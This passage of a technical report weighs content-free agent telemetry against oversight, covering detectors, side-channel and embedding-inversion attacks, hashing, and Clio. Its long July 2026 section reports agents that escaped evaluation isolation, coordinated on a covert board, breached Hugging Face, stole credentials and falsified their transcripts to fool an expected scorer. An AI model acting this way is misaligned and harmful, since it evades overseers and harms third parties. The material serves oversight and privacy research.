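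Some attacks do not appear in the agent's own record. For example, a tampered MCP server can read a credentials file by itself while it answers an ordinary request. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, therefore recorded system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files or connect to the network. From 4,047 sessions, they calculated counts, rates and numbers of distinct paths and addresses, but used no specific names. These features were enough to distinguish attacked sessions from normal ones, and adding similar features from the agent's tool calls generally helped. The test favours detection somewhat, because a session counted as attacked only if the recorded evidence showed the attack taking effect. To store only the counts, a runtime would have to calculate them before storage, because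 the raw system-call record contains full commands and file paths.

### Finding the step that went wrong

After an alert is confirmed, someone has to find where the session went wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the record this requires. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems. For each run, experts marked the step at which failure became inevitable and the component responsible, such as the planner or a particular agent. A language-model agent then tried to identify both from different versions of the trace.

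| Trace | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without task, configuration and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Leaving out the inputs caused most of the loss in diagnostic value. An agent's wrong answer may be its own mistake or a correct response to bad information from another agent, and you need the input to tell which. An operator who stores replies but not prompts therefore still records many of the secrets, without much of the information needed to diagnose failures.

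Even the smallest of these traces contains the full text of every agent's output. Chen and colleagues did not test a record without content, which would presumably give worse results. With the complete trace, the method still named the wrong step in 70% of cases, and letting it re-run the agent from suspected steps raised its accuracy only to 33%.

High accuracy without content can also be misleading. In three of the sets that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of the agents in those sets had given up, and by convention the label marked the point where they did. When the researchers could confirm a failure's decisive step by replaying the run, the rule did little better than chance.

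### Exporting a score instead of the text

A detector needs the text only while it calculates a score. The runtime, or a gateway between the agent and its tools, could compute the embeddings, score the session, and then discard the text and embeddings. The telemetry store would receive only the score and the detector's version. A score rounded to ten levels carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per session. Zavrak's embeddings for a single tool call contain 768 numbers, or 24,576 bits at the usual 32 bits each.

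Detection can take little compute. One of Naagarajan and Streif's detectors used only the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt, and reached an AUROC of 0.787. Scoring a run took about a millisecond on one processor core. However, only an operator who runs the model has access to its activations. In Zavrak's detector, the most demanding step is computing the embeddings. Zavrak suggests caching them for recurring calls, but the cache would be another data store to protect.

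The compromise works least well when a reviewer receives an alert. There are 139 false alerts for each real one, and a score of 0.9 without the text gives the reviewer almost no way to tell whether the alert is real. The runtime could hold the text briefly and release it only for flagged sessions. At the error rates in the example, this would disclose the text of 10.8% of all sessions, nearly all of them harmless.

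Operators also can't apply a better detector to text they have discarded, just as Khan and K S could not have corrected their classifier from the Soei ledger alone. Training a detector requires text too. Zavrak separately tested a GAT detector on RAS-Eval and reached an AUROC of 0.800 with a tenth of the labelled sessions and 0.944 with all of them. Since the detectors Abbasi and colleagues trained on one benchmark failed on another, a company would probably have to collect and label some of its own sessions.

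Naagarajan and Streif warn that an operator could use a lightweight detector to find failed runs and drop them without reporting them, and they recommend keeping the alerts in the audit trail. An agent with shell access might be able to alter a detector that runs under the same account, which is a reason to run the detector in a separate gateway.

A yes-or-no check can be easier to interpret than a score. *AgentShield* (2026) describes a system that gives the agent fake tools and credentials and checks certain arguments against an allowlist. An agent doing its normal work has little reason to use a fake credential. If it does, the runtime can record "decoy used" and the time without storing the command. A reviewer can tell what happened from that record, but an attack that avoids the decoys won't produce one.

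### Turning stored embeddings back into text

Keeping the embeddings would let operators rescore old sessions, but attackers who steal them can often reconstruct the original text, even though a person can't read it from the numbers. One method, vec2text, guesses the text and then repeatedly corrects the guess by comparing its embedding with the stolen one.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used vec2text to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from their embeddings. With one OpenAI model's embeddings, vec2text recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spaces at the ends. The exact-match rate understates the exposure, because a reconstruction with one wrong word can still reveal an illness. Elaasar and Lopes caution that their results cover one attack and a particular set of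 texts, and they call for access controls on stored embeddings.

The attacks have also become easier to carry out. According to *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), vec2text needs about 5 million pairs of texts and embeddings to train a separate attack for each embedding model. The paper's own method works on any embedding model without this training, and it recovered sensitive information from more than 80% of the Enron e-mails in its test. *ALGEN* (2025) describes an attack that needs only a few leaked samples. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) finds that every reconstruction attack it surveys requires either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs. Anyone can download the embedding model that Zavrak's detector uses, so an attacker can get that access.

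These studies do not establish how often an attacker could recover a random password, which has no meaning to guide the guesses. The web-shop command, at 96 characters, is also slightly longer than the texts that Elaasar and Lopes tested. But an attacker who knew the rest of the command could try likely passwords in it, embed each version, and look for an exact match with the stored numbers. The attacker could find a weak password this way even if vec2text could not reconstruct it.

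Combining a session's embeddings before storage gives only partial protection. Zavrak's tree-based detectors use the average and maximum of each number in the embeddings across all calls in the session, which blurs the individual texts. But in a session with a single tool call, both equal the original embedding.

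## What sizes, timings and hashes reveal

Even if an operator discards both the text and the embeddings, the remaining sizes, times and identifiers can disclose content. The clearest evidence comes from network traffic. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) inferred the topics of people's chatbot questions from the sizes and timings of encrypted messages.

### Topics from encrypted traffic

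A chatbot usually streams its reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text, but common methods add only a constant number of bytes to each message. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, a government or another customer on a café's Wi-Fi, can therefore work out the length of each piece of text.

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn sequences of token lengths into likely sentences. They reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which summarises this line of research, gives the figures as 27% and 53%.

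McDonald and Bar Or tried to recover only the topic, and their attack also works on some services that send several tokens at once. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, counting a model offered by two hosts as two. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the size of each encrypted message in the reply and the time since the previous one, then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the target topic. They tested the classifiers on 20 versions of the question not used in training.

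The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 50% here. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored at least 97%. Sizes generally revealed more than timings. With Mistral Large, for instance, sizes alone gave 100.0% and timings alone at most 64.3%. Google's Gemini models sent about 18 to 56 tokens at a time and were harder to attack, with scores of 82% to 84%. Timings were slightly more useful than sizes for attacking these models.

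Nearly half of the conversations in the data were about money laundering, a topic that would be very rare in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. They report that, for 17 models, an attacker could identify 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. If the attacker tried to identify 50%, precision would be 10.5% or less for all but eight models.

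The 100% is based on a fairly small test. A single false alarm among 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the Quora set, would give exactly the 10.5% that appears several times in the results:

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,343) ≈ 0.105

A classifier that raises no false alarms in 2,343 attempts could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 780, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, it would raise about 13 false alarms in 10,000 conversations, and at 20% recall only about 1.5% of its alerts would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading their results conservatively. They also expect an attacker with more training data, or with several conversations from the same person, to do better.

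### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure in October, while other providers declined or did not respond. OpenAI's fix adds random text of varying length to the streamed messages, and Azure copied that fix. On Azure's version of GPT-4o mini, this padding lowered the AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%.

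The researchers also simulated two other defences on OpenAI's version of the same model. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, although it helped much more with most other models. Adding fake messages lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

According to *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of the research, the remaining risk on Azure is no longer practical. A score of 92.9% can be consistent with this because it comes from a test in which the target topic was common. Before the fixes, two models with similar scores had a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall.

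*NetEcho* (2025) describes an attack on medical and legal applications that recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation, despite the providers' defences. Guessing is presumably easier because each application covers a narrow subject.

### Recognising agents and their tasks

Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because each tool call adds its own pauses and bursts. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to use encrypted traffic to tell 50 agents apart. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.866.

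They then inferred users' occupations from the agents each person used over time. They sorted occupations into 12 groups and counted a result as correct if the right group was among the top three guesses, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Accuracy was 73.9% for simulated users in jobs where language models are especially relevant and 58.9% for those across all occupations. For 49 real participants, it was 69.1%, based on the agents they preferred to use. Accuracy rose with the number of agents in a person's history, so records that reveal little about a single session can reveal someone's job when collected over a few months.

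Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, including coding, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier identified the kind of task about 85% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Without any features based on size, its accuracy was 54.0% or 58.7%, depending on how the team was organised. An operator who removes every byte count but keeps exact times may therefore reveal what kind of task the agents are doing.

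The conditions favoured the attacker because all the agents used the same small model on a local server and the classifier had seen examples of every kind of task. When the researchers trained the classifier on teams with one structure and tested it on teams with another, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

Overseers could use the same methods. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could audit locally run agents such as Claude Code from their traffic, without reading anyone's text. The best of 13 methods distinguished five types of work with 72.7% accuracy. For individual steps, such as a search or a code edit, the best accuracy was 46.2% across 47 categories. These scores may be too high, because Li and colleagues split each task's sessions at random between training and test data, a practice that greatly inflated the scores in Zavrak's experiment.

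All 13 methods classified more than 90% of sessions correctly as harmless or malicious, but a method that never raised an alarm would have scored 90.4%, because 189 of the 209 test sessions were harmless. Four methods caught nearly every attack on a website but none of the sessions in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape its sandbox, because that traffic looked like ordinary programming. Another four did fairly well on all three kinds of misuse, though the test contained only 20 malicious sessions.

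Websites may also want to identify the agents that visit them. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) proposes a framework that does this by combining several layers of evidence.

### From a network to a telemetry store

Someone watching a network has to infer tool use from pauses and bursts, but someone with access to a telemetry store can read the tool's name, the exact sizes and the order of the calls, often for months of work. The providers' padding doesn't hide the sizes here either. For most streamed text, OpenClaw counts only the bytes of new text, so the total presumably excludes the random filler.

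However, telemetry usually lacks the detail that made Whisper Leak possible. OpenClaw records one total size for each model reply, while McDonald and Bar Or had the size of every piece. In a separate test with single chatbots, Pouryousef and colleagues tried to sort prompts into six categories. They were right 67.4% of the time using detailed features of the response traffic, but only 37.1% of the time using its total volume.

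Totals can still reveal specific details of a task. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024), which McDonald and Bar Or cite, showed that the number of output tokens can reveal the target language of a translation or the result of a classification. The attacker in that study had to estimate the number from the response time, but telemetry often records it exactly.

A reader who already knows most of a text can learn the most from its length. OpenClaw would record that the command in the web-shop repair has 96 characters. A colleague who knows the 79 characters around the password can work out that the password has 17.

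Subtracting a count in one record from a count in another can also reveal a file's approximate length. Each model call's span in OpenClaw includes the number of characters in the messages sent so far. In the repair, the agent reads the configuration file between the first and second calls, so the second count should exceed the first by the length of the file plus that of the short request to read it. Someone with copies of the company's files could use that difference to work out which one the agent opened.

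### Guessing a hashed value

A hash hides a value only if there are too many possible values to try. Suppose a runtime stores the SHA-256 hash of a six-digit login code. There are 10⁶ possible codes, and an attacker who can make 10⁹ guesses a second can hash them all in

10⁶ / 10⁹ = 0.001 seconds

The attacker then looks for the stored hash in the list. Hashing all ten-digit phone numbers would take ten seconds. File paths and user names can be just as easy to find, because people choose them in predictable ways.

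DenchClaw, a product built on OpenClaw, used to identify each installation by a hash of the computer's name. According to DenchClaw's *Telemetry* (2026), the developers replaced the hash in March 2026 because it "could theoretically be reversed". The new identifier is a random number, so an attacker can't recover a name from it. But it survives restarts and upgrades, so anyone with the data can follow one installation for months and see the length of each chat message.

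A salt doesn't protect a hashed code if the attacker knows the salt, because trying all million possible codes with it still takes about a millisecond. A keyed hash, such as HMAC, mixes a secret key into the calculation. If the key is a random 128-bit number, an attacker without it would need about 10²² years to try every key at the same speed. An attacker who has the key only needs to try the million codes, so the operator has to keep the key outside the telemetry store and out of the agent's reach.

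The key also makes investigations slower. An investigator who wants to know whether an agent opened a certain file has to ask the key's holder to hash the path. If the operator loses the key, nobody can check a suspected path against the old records.

### Rotating identifiers

A keyed hash still lets readers link records of the same file, and they may guess which file an agent opens every morning. SlotGuard prevents such links between sessions by changing its key for each one. If an operator changes the key weekly or monthly instead, readers can link records only within that week or month.

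The Soei study gives an idea of the cost. The median gap between the sessions that its path hashes linked was 8.8 days. If Soei had changed its key every week, any gap longer than seven days would have crossed at least one change, so at least half of the links would have disappeared. With a 30-day key, a pair 8.8 days apart has a

1 − 8.8 / 30 ≈ 71%

chance of falling within a single period. If the operator keeps the old keys, an investigator who already suspects a particular file can still trace it by having its path hashed with each one. But the investigator can't discover a connection that nobody suspected.

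### Size ranges and long sequences

An exact size between 1 and 1,000,000 bytes carries up to log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits of information. A designer could instead divide this span into 12 ranges, each about 3.2 times as wide as the one before, and record only the range. The range carries up to log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. The web-shop command would fall into the range from 32 to 99 characters, so the colleague would learn only that the password has at most 20 characters.

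An investigator could still see an agent's typical output jump from 10 kB to 1 MB, but could no longer match an output to a stolen file by its exact size. The investigator also couldn't tell whether 100 kB or 300 kB had left the company.

Ranges are much less protective in a long record. Fifty of them carry up to

50 × log₂ 12 ≈ 179 bits

or nine times as much as one exact size. Singling out one session among ten million takes only about 23.3 bits, so seven ranges could be enough. These are upper limits, because they assume that every range is equally common and that each step is independent of the others. Real agents repeat themselves, and most of their outputs probably fall into a few ranges. But even if each step contributed only one bit, 24 steps could identify the session.

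Suppose a developer posts the transcript of a session on a public forum to ask for help. Anyone with access to the telemetry can search for a session with the same tools in the same order and the same size ranges. If the store gives each user a permanent identifier, they can then look up everything else it recorded about that developer's agent, even if the identifier is random and the store contains no names.

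An operator could prevent this by using a new identifier for each session, but would then have trouble noticing an attack spread over several sessions. The operator could instead store daily counts rather than sequences, but then detectors based on the order of tool calls, such as the one Liu and colleagues tested, would no longer work. In Li and colleagues' data, knowing the order of an agent's steps helped distinguish types of work better than knowing only the mix of steps, so order is useful to both overseers and snoopers.

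### Padding and delayed batches

Someone watching the network connection to the telemetry collector could also tell from the uploads when an agent was active, even if they couldn't read them. A runtime can hide this by sending uploads of a fixed size on a fixed schedule, with padding to fill unused space. Padding by a random amount is weaker, because someone who sees the same message many times can average out the random part.

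Fixed-size uploads use more bandwidth, but investigators lose no information because the collector can discard the padding. Delayed batches, however, weaken oversight. If a runtime uploads once a minute, an alert can arrive up to a minute late, and by then an agent may have deleted thousands of orders. An agent that stops the exporter or crashes the machine can also destroy records still waiting to be uploaded.

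Batching doesn't hide a developer's working hours from people with access to the store if each span still includes its exact start time. To hide those hours, the operator also has to round the times, perhaps to the hour, with a sequence number to preserve the order. An investigator may then be unable to match a tool call to its entry in the database's own log.

### OpenClaw's byte counts and hashed identifiers

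OpenClaw exports the size of each model request and response in both its metrics and its spans. The metrics use histograms, which count how many calls fall into each size range, while the spans contain the exact sizes. An operator who wants only ranges has to replace or drop the exact sizes at the collector.

The histograms can also reveal exact sizes, because OpenTelemetry histograms normally include the sum of all the values. OpenClaw's example configuration exports metrics every 60 seconds. A personal assistant may make only one model call in that time, in which case the sum is that call's exact size. A longer interval would combine more calls but delay alerts.

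OpenClaw exports the provider's request identifier only as a hash. These identifiers are usually long and random, so an attacker can't guess them. But OpenClaw doesn't document whether the hash uses a key. Without a key, anyone who obtains the provider's logs can hash the identifiers in them and find the matching spans. If the logs contain prompts, that person can connect the prompts to the operator's telemetry. An investigator may need this connection, and a keyed hash would let the operator decide who can make it.

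| OpenClaw field | What it can reveal | Safer form | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and response bytes; prompt characters | which file the agent read | 12 ranges | matching an output to a known file |
| Command length | length of an unknown part, such as a password | 12 ranges | telling similar commands apart |
| Hashed request identifier | the matching entry in the provider's log | keyed hash with a monthly key | matching logs without the key's holder |

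An operator could also keep the exact values for a week and only the ranges after that. Investigators would then have full detail for attacks noticed within a week, while an intruder who copied the store would get only one week of exact sizes.

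## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack and what its investigators had to read

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An alert exposed the agents on 19 July, 11 days after they had begun to organise, so a week of exact records would have been too little. The investigation is the strongest case for keeping content, because investigators had to read the agents' messages and reasoning text to learn why they attacked.

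### The attack

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

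*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

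Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its own models on 20 July.

### What the investigators read

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. The message board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. No one could read all this in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

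The investigators also had to establish that they had the right transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators sampled messages from the board, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and could find the writers of only three in this set. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then searched for every transcript that contained the board's address and supplied 1,196. With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the tool call that wrote them.

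### The same questions without content

The table lists the main questions and the records used to answer each one. Neither report discusses what a content-free record would have shown, so the last column is an inference. It assumes that the runtime recorded each call's tool, time, duration, outcome, session and destination.

| Question | Answer | Records used | Content-free record (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
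| How many agents took part? | about 1,200 on the board, 700 in the attack | transcripts, searched and classified by their text | board users, yes; attackers, only roughly |
| Which models? | internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's labels | yes |
| When, and in what order? | board from 8 July, attack from 11 July | text, with reconstructed times | times, yes; the purpose of each step, no |
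| Who was in contact with whom? | hundreds of agents, several of them coordinators | messages matched to transcripts | who used the board, but not who instructed whom |
| Why did they attack? | mainly to learn how their work would be scored | messages and reasoning | no |
| Did they know it was out of scope? | often | reasoning | no |
| Did they hide their actions? | some altered their own records | commands, outputs and reasoning | no |

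For some of these questions, metadata would have been better evidence. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from timestamps that agents happened to see, for example in replies to web requests. When they tested this method on known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test also overrepresented stretches with many known times. A record of the time of every call, without its content, would have made these estimates unnecessary.

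The investigators also could not tell at first whether each name in the messages belonged to a single agent, because agents chose the names they signed with. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began to sign messages cryptographically. If the runtime had attached a session identifier to each entry, it would have been clear who wrote it. Even the full text does not explain why many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs. If so, that process's log would be the place to check.

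### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents had a goal other than finding the answers to their test. Finding the answers was the usual explanation in July, and Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to generate the string that proved success on any task. They did not submit it because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how this scorer worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the string.

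Tool names, times and destinations don't reveal a mistaken belief of this kind. An agent that downloads a private dataset to find an answer produces the same events as one that downloads it to study the scorer. But the two cases need different remedies, because moving the answers out of reach would do little about agents that already have them.

The evidence for this motive is limited. An AI model labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When asked for each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail and consider the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI's report, published the same day, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal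 solutions. The two teams reached different accounts of the motive even though both had access to the text, and without it they would have had almost no evidence of motive.

Reasoning text also records what agents considered but did not do, which a log of actions would not show. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it could e-mail a dataset's owner from a compromised account, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that thought about alerting a human, but none did.

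According to The Decoder, METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. A company that keeps only content-free records could log the incidents but could hardly investigate the motives behind them.

### The alarms that went off

Coarse signals raised alarms, several of them before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected something inside OpenAI's research network scanning for services to connect to. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and linked it to the improvised message board in use at the time, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the package store. After finding that someone had gained administrator access, responders took the store offline and replaced it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The 19 July alert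 about unusual requests to an identity service finally led OpenAI to the attack.

None of these alerts depended on prompts or reasoning. In June, the responders learned about the message board and still let the evaluation continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board's existence or significance at the time. It is not clear that recording more content would have helped, because what was missing was a decision to stop the evaluation.

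Simple counts could also have exposed the second board, though this too is an inference. Between 8 and 13 July, agents created about 973,000 entries that were fragments of files, or roughly 195,000 a day, in a store they needed only for installing packages. By 20 July, the area of the store that held the board had about 20 million entries in all. On a first inspection, the investigators judged that fewer than 5% of the entries other than messages came from ordinary use, so the total was more than 20 times what ordinary use would have produced.

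A count of outside connections would have been clearer still. An evaluation without internet access should make none, so even one is worth investigating. This is much easier than finding attacks among ordinary sessions, where the detectors in earlier experiments raised many false alarms for each real attack. However, the agents reached the internet through an internal service, so the runtime's record might have listed only that service as the destination. The operator would have needed a second record at the edge of the network.

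In a separate case, agents reportedly gained access in June to an online portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, but this became known only in August. If so, a dated list of the domains each run contacted could have shortened the delay. An alert could have fired the first time a run contacted a government domain that its task did not require. Without an alert, staff who learned of the Hugging Face attack in July could still have searched the June list for other unexpected destinations. Neither step requires storing what the agent typed or saw, although the domains themselves can be sensitive.

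### Credentials in the evidence

The copy of the board that investigators used to explain the attack also contained working credentials and other people's private data. On 10 July, an agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens to the board, and other agents later added credentials for the company's own systems. Agents also shared private database records there.

The agents wrote their messages as folder names. A runtime that treats folder names as harmless metadata would have stored those messages, including the credentials in them, even with every content-recording setting turned off. Soei hashes paths, which would have kept the messages out of the ledger but also left investigators unable to read them.

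OpenAI's report also shows what can happen to secrets that stay in a shared store. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store, and used it to regain administrator access. An agent that could read a telemetry store containing credentials could do the same.

Credentials were useful evidence too. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had placed on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. This was the first sign that both companies were investigating the same incident. An OpenAI server name and an account on the outside service, which Hugging Face had also seen, strengthened the link. The companies could have matched the credentials by comparing hashes instead, but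 only if their software had first recognised each token.

Neither report describes how the investigators handled credentials or third-party data in the records. OpenAI confirmed that the transcripts it gave the investigators were unredacted. The redactions that Wijk and colleagues explain in their published report mostly protect OpenAI's intellectual property, although some hide account names and outside services. OpenAI says it preserved the files on the outside service and removed them from public view, but it does not say who could read the copies or when it would delete them.

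Hugging Face analysed about 17,600 logged events with GLM 5.2, an openly available model, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It used this model after the safeguards of commercial models had failed to distinguish its staff from attackers. The model ran on the company's own hardware, so the logs and the stolen credentials in them never left its systems. This protects the credentials from a model provider, but not from anyone inside the company who can open the logs.

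### What stored text can prove

Investigators also have to check whether the transcripts are accurate. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls whose recorded command or output differs from what happened. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" and there was no pause.

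A content-free event for this call could have recorded a successful shell command with a short duration, which looks normal. A reader with only the command's text would expect a pause but could not check whether it happened. Comparing the text with the duration shows that the call ended too soon to have included the pause, provided that the runtime measures the duration somewhere the agent cannot reach.

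The falsified calls that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI means a different set of attempts or logs.

The AI readers were another source of error. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Outsiders have even less evidence, because OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning in the published report.

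Reasoning text is informative only if it reflects what drives the model's actions. The agents in July stated their plans openly in their reasoning, perhaps because they did not expect the scorer to check it. OpenAI has reportedly said that the reasoning of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. If so, Astra's stored reasoning would be weaker evidence of motive than the July transcripts but would expose just as many secrets.

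### OpenAI's wider monitoring

OpenAI had long monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents. In response to the attack, it extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most capable models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors examine reasoning, individual tool actions and sequences of actions. Sequences matter because each step can look harmless by itself, as when an agent reads a file, compresses it and then contacts an outside server.

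OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule addresses what went wrong in June more directly than the additional reading does. OpenAI is also adding coarse signals, such as those from consistent monitoring of network and identity activity.

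OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and it does not say how many false alarms the monitors raise.

Retrospective review justifies archiving text, but monitoring alone does not, because a monitor can read text as it arrives and then discard it. After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning from millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the research model. It could check this only because it had already saved the text when the question arose.

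### How long the text was needed

If OpenAI had deleted all content after seven days, the oldest text remaining when the alert came on 19 July would have dated from 12 July. The records of the board's founding and of the hours in which most agents joined the attack would have been gone. A 30-day limit would have preserved text back to 19 June, covering the first administrator break-in on 26 June but not the first message between agents on 12 May.

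An operator could delete content after a short period by default and suspend deletion whenever an alert fires, subject to any legal retention periods. With a seven-day limit, a suspension on 27 June would have saved everything from 20 June on, including all the text about the attack. Somebody would still have to take a coarse alert seriously enough to preserve the records, but that is a smaller step than stopping an evaluation.

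The case for keeping content is also stronger for these agents than for most others. They were working on benchmark tasks, so their original prompts contained no customer's private text, and the third-party secrets entered the record because the agents took them. A personal assistant such as OpenClaw handles its owner's messages from the first prompt, so the same archive would expose private text in every ordinary session.

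## Clio and other ways to read content but keep only aggregates

An operator can learn how people use a personal assistant without letting staff open an archive of private messages. Software can read the messages and show staff only summaries of what large groups of sessions have in common. A risk score computed inside the runtime, by contrast, describes one session. The best-documented system that produces such group summaries is Clio, which Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude models.

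### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a pipeline in which language models read the content and analysts see only the final results. The table follows the web-shop repair through this pipeline, with invented outputs.

| Step | What the software does | Result for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Extract features | A model answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done | "Repair an online shop that fails to start after an update" |
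| Cluster | An algorithm groups answers with similar embeddings | a group with other failed updates |
| Apply minimum sizes | Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts | the group stays if enough other people had similar problems |
| Summarise | A second model reads a sample of the group's answers and writes a title and a short description | "Fix web applications that fail after an update" |
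| Check privacy | Another model reads the descriptions, and Clio removes groups that reveal private information | the group stays |

The clustering algorithm, k-means, starts with *k* provisional centres. It assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Clio then arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

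The prompts for the first two models tell them to leave out private information, including anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. The database password would reach an analyst only if the first model copied it into its answer, the second used it to describe the whole group, and the final check missed it. That is unlikely for a password from a single session, but three of these four protections depend on a model following instructions, and only the minimum group sizes are fixed rules. Clio reduces the number of people who read a secret, but the original transcript, including the password, stays in Anthropic's storage for as long as the ordinary retention rules allow.

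### The 2024 tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 synthetic conversations in several languages, which a model had written to fit known categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. This is good evidence that Clio is accurate on common, clearly defined topics, but weaker evidence for unusual ones.

A privacy test followed 5,000 real conversations through the pipeline and found no private information in the final groups. The number of groups limits what this result can prove. If there were 100 groups, for instance, a system that leaked private information in 3% of groups would still have about a 5% chance of passing.

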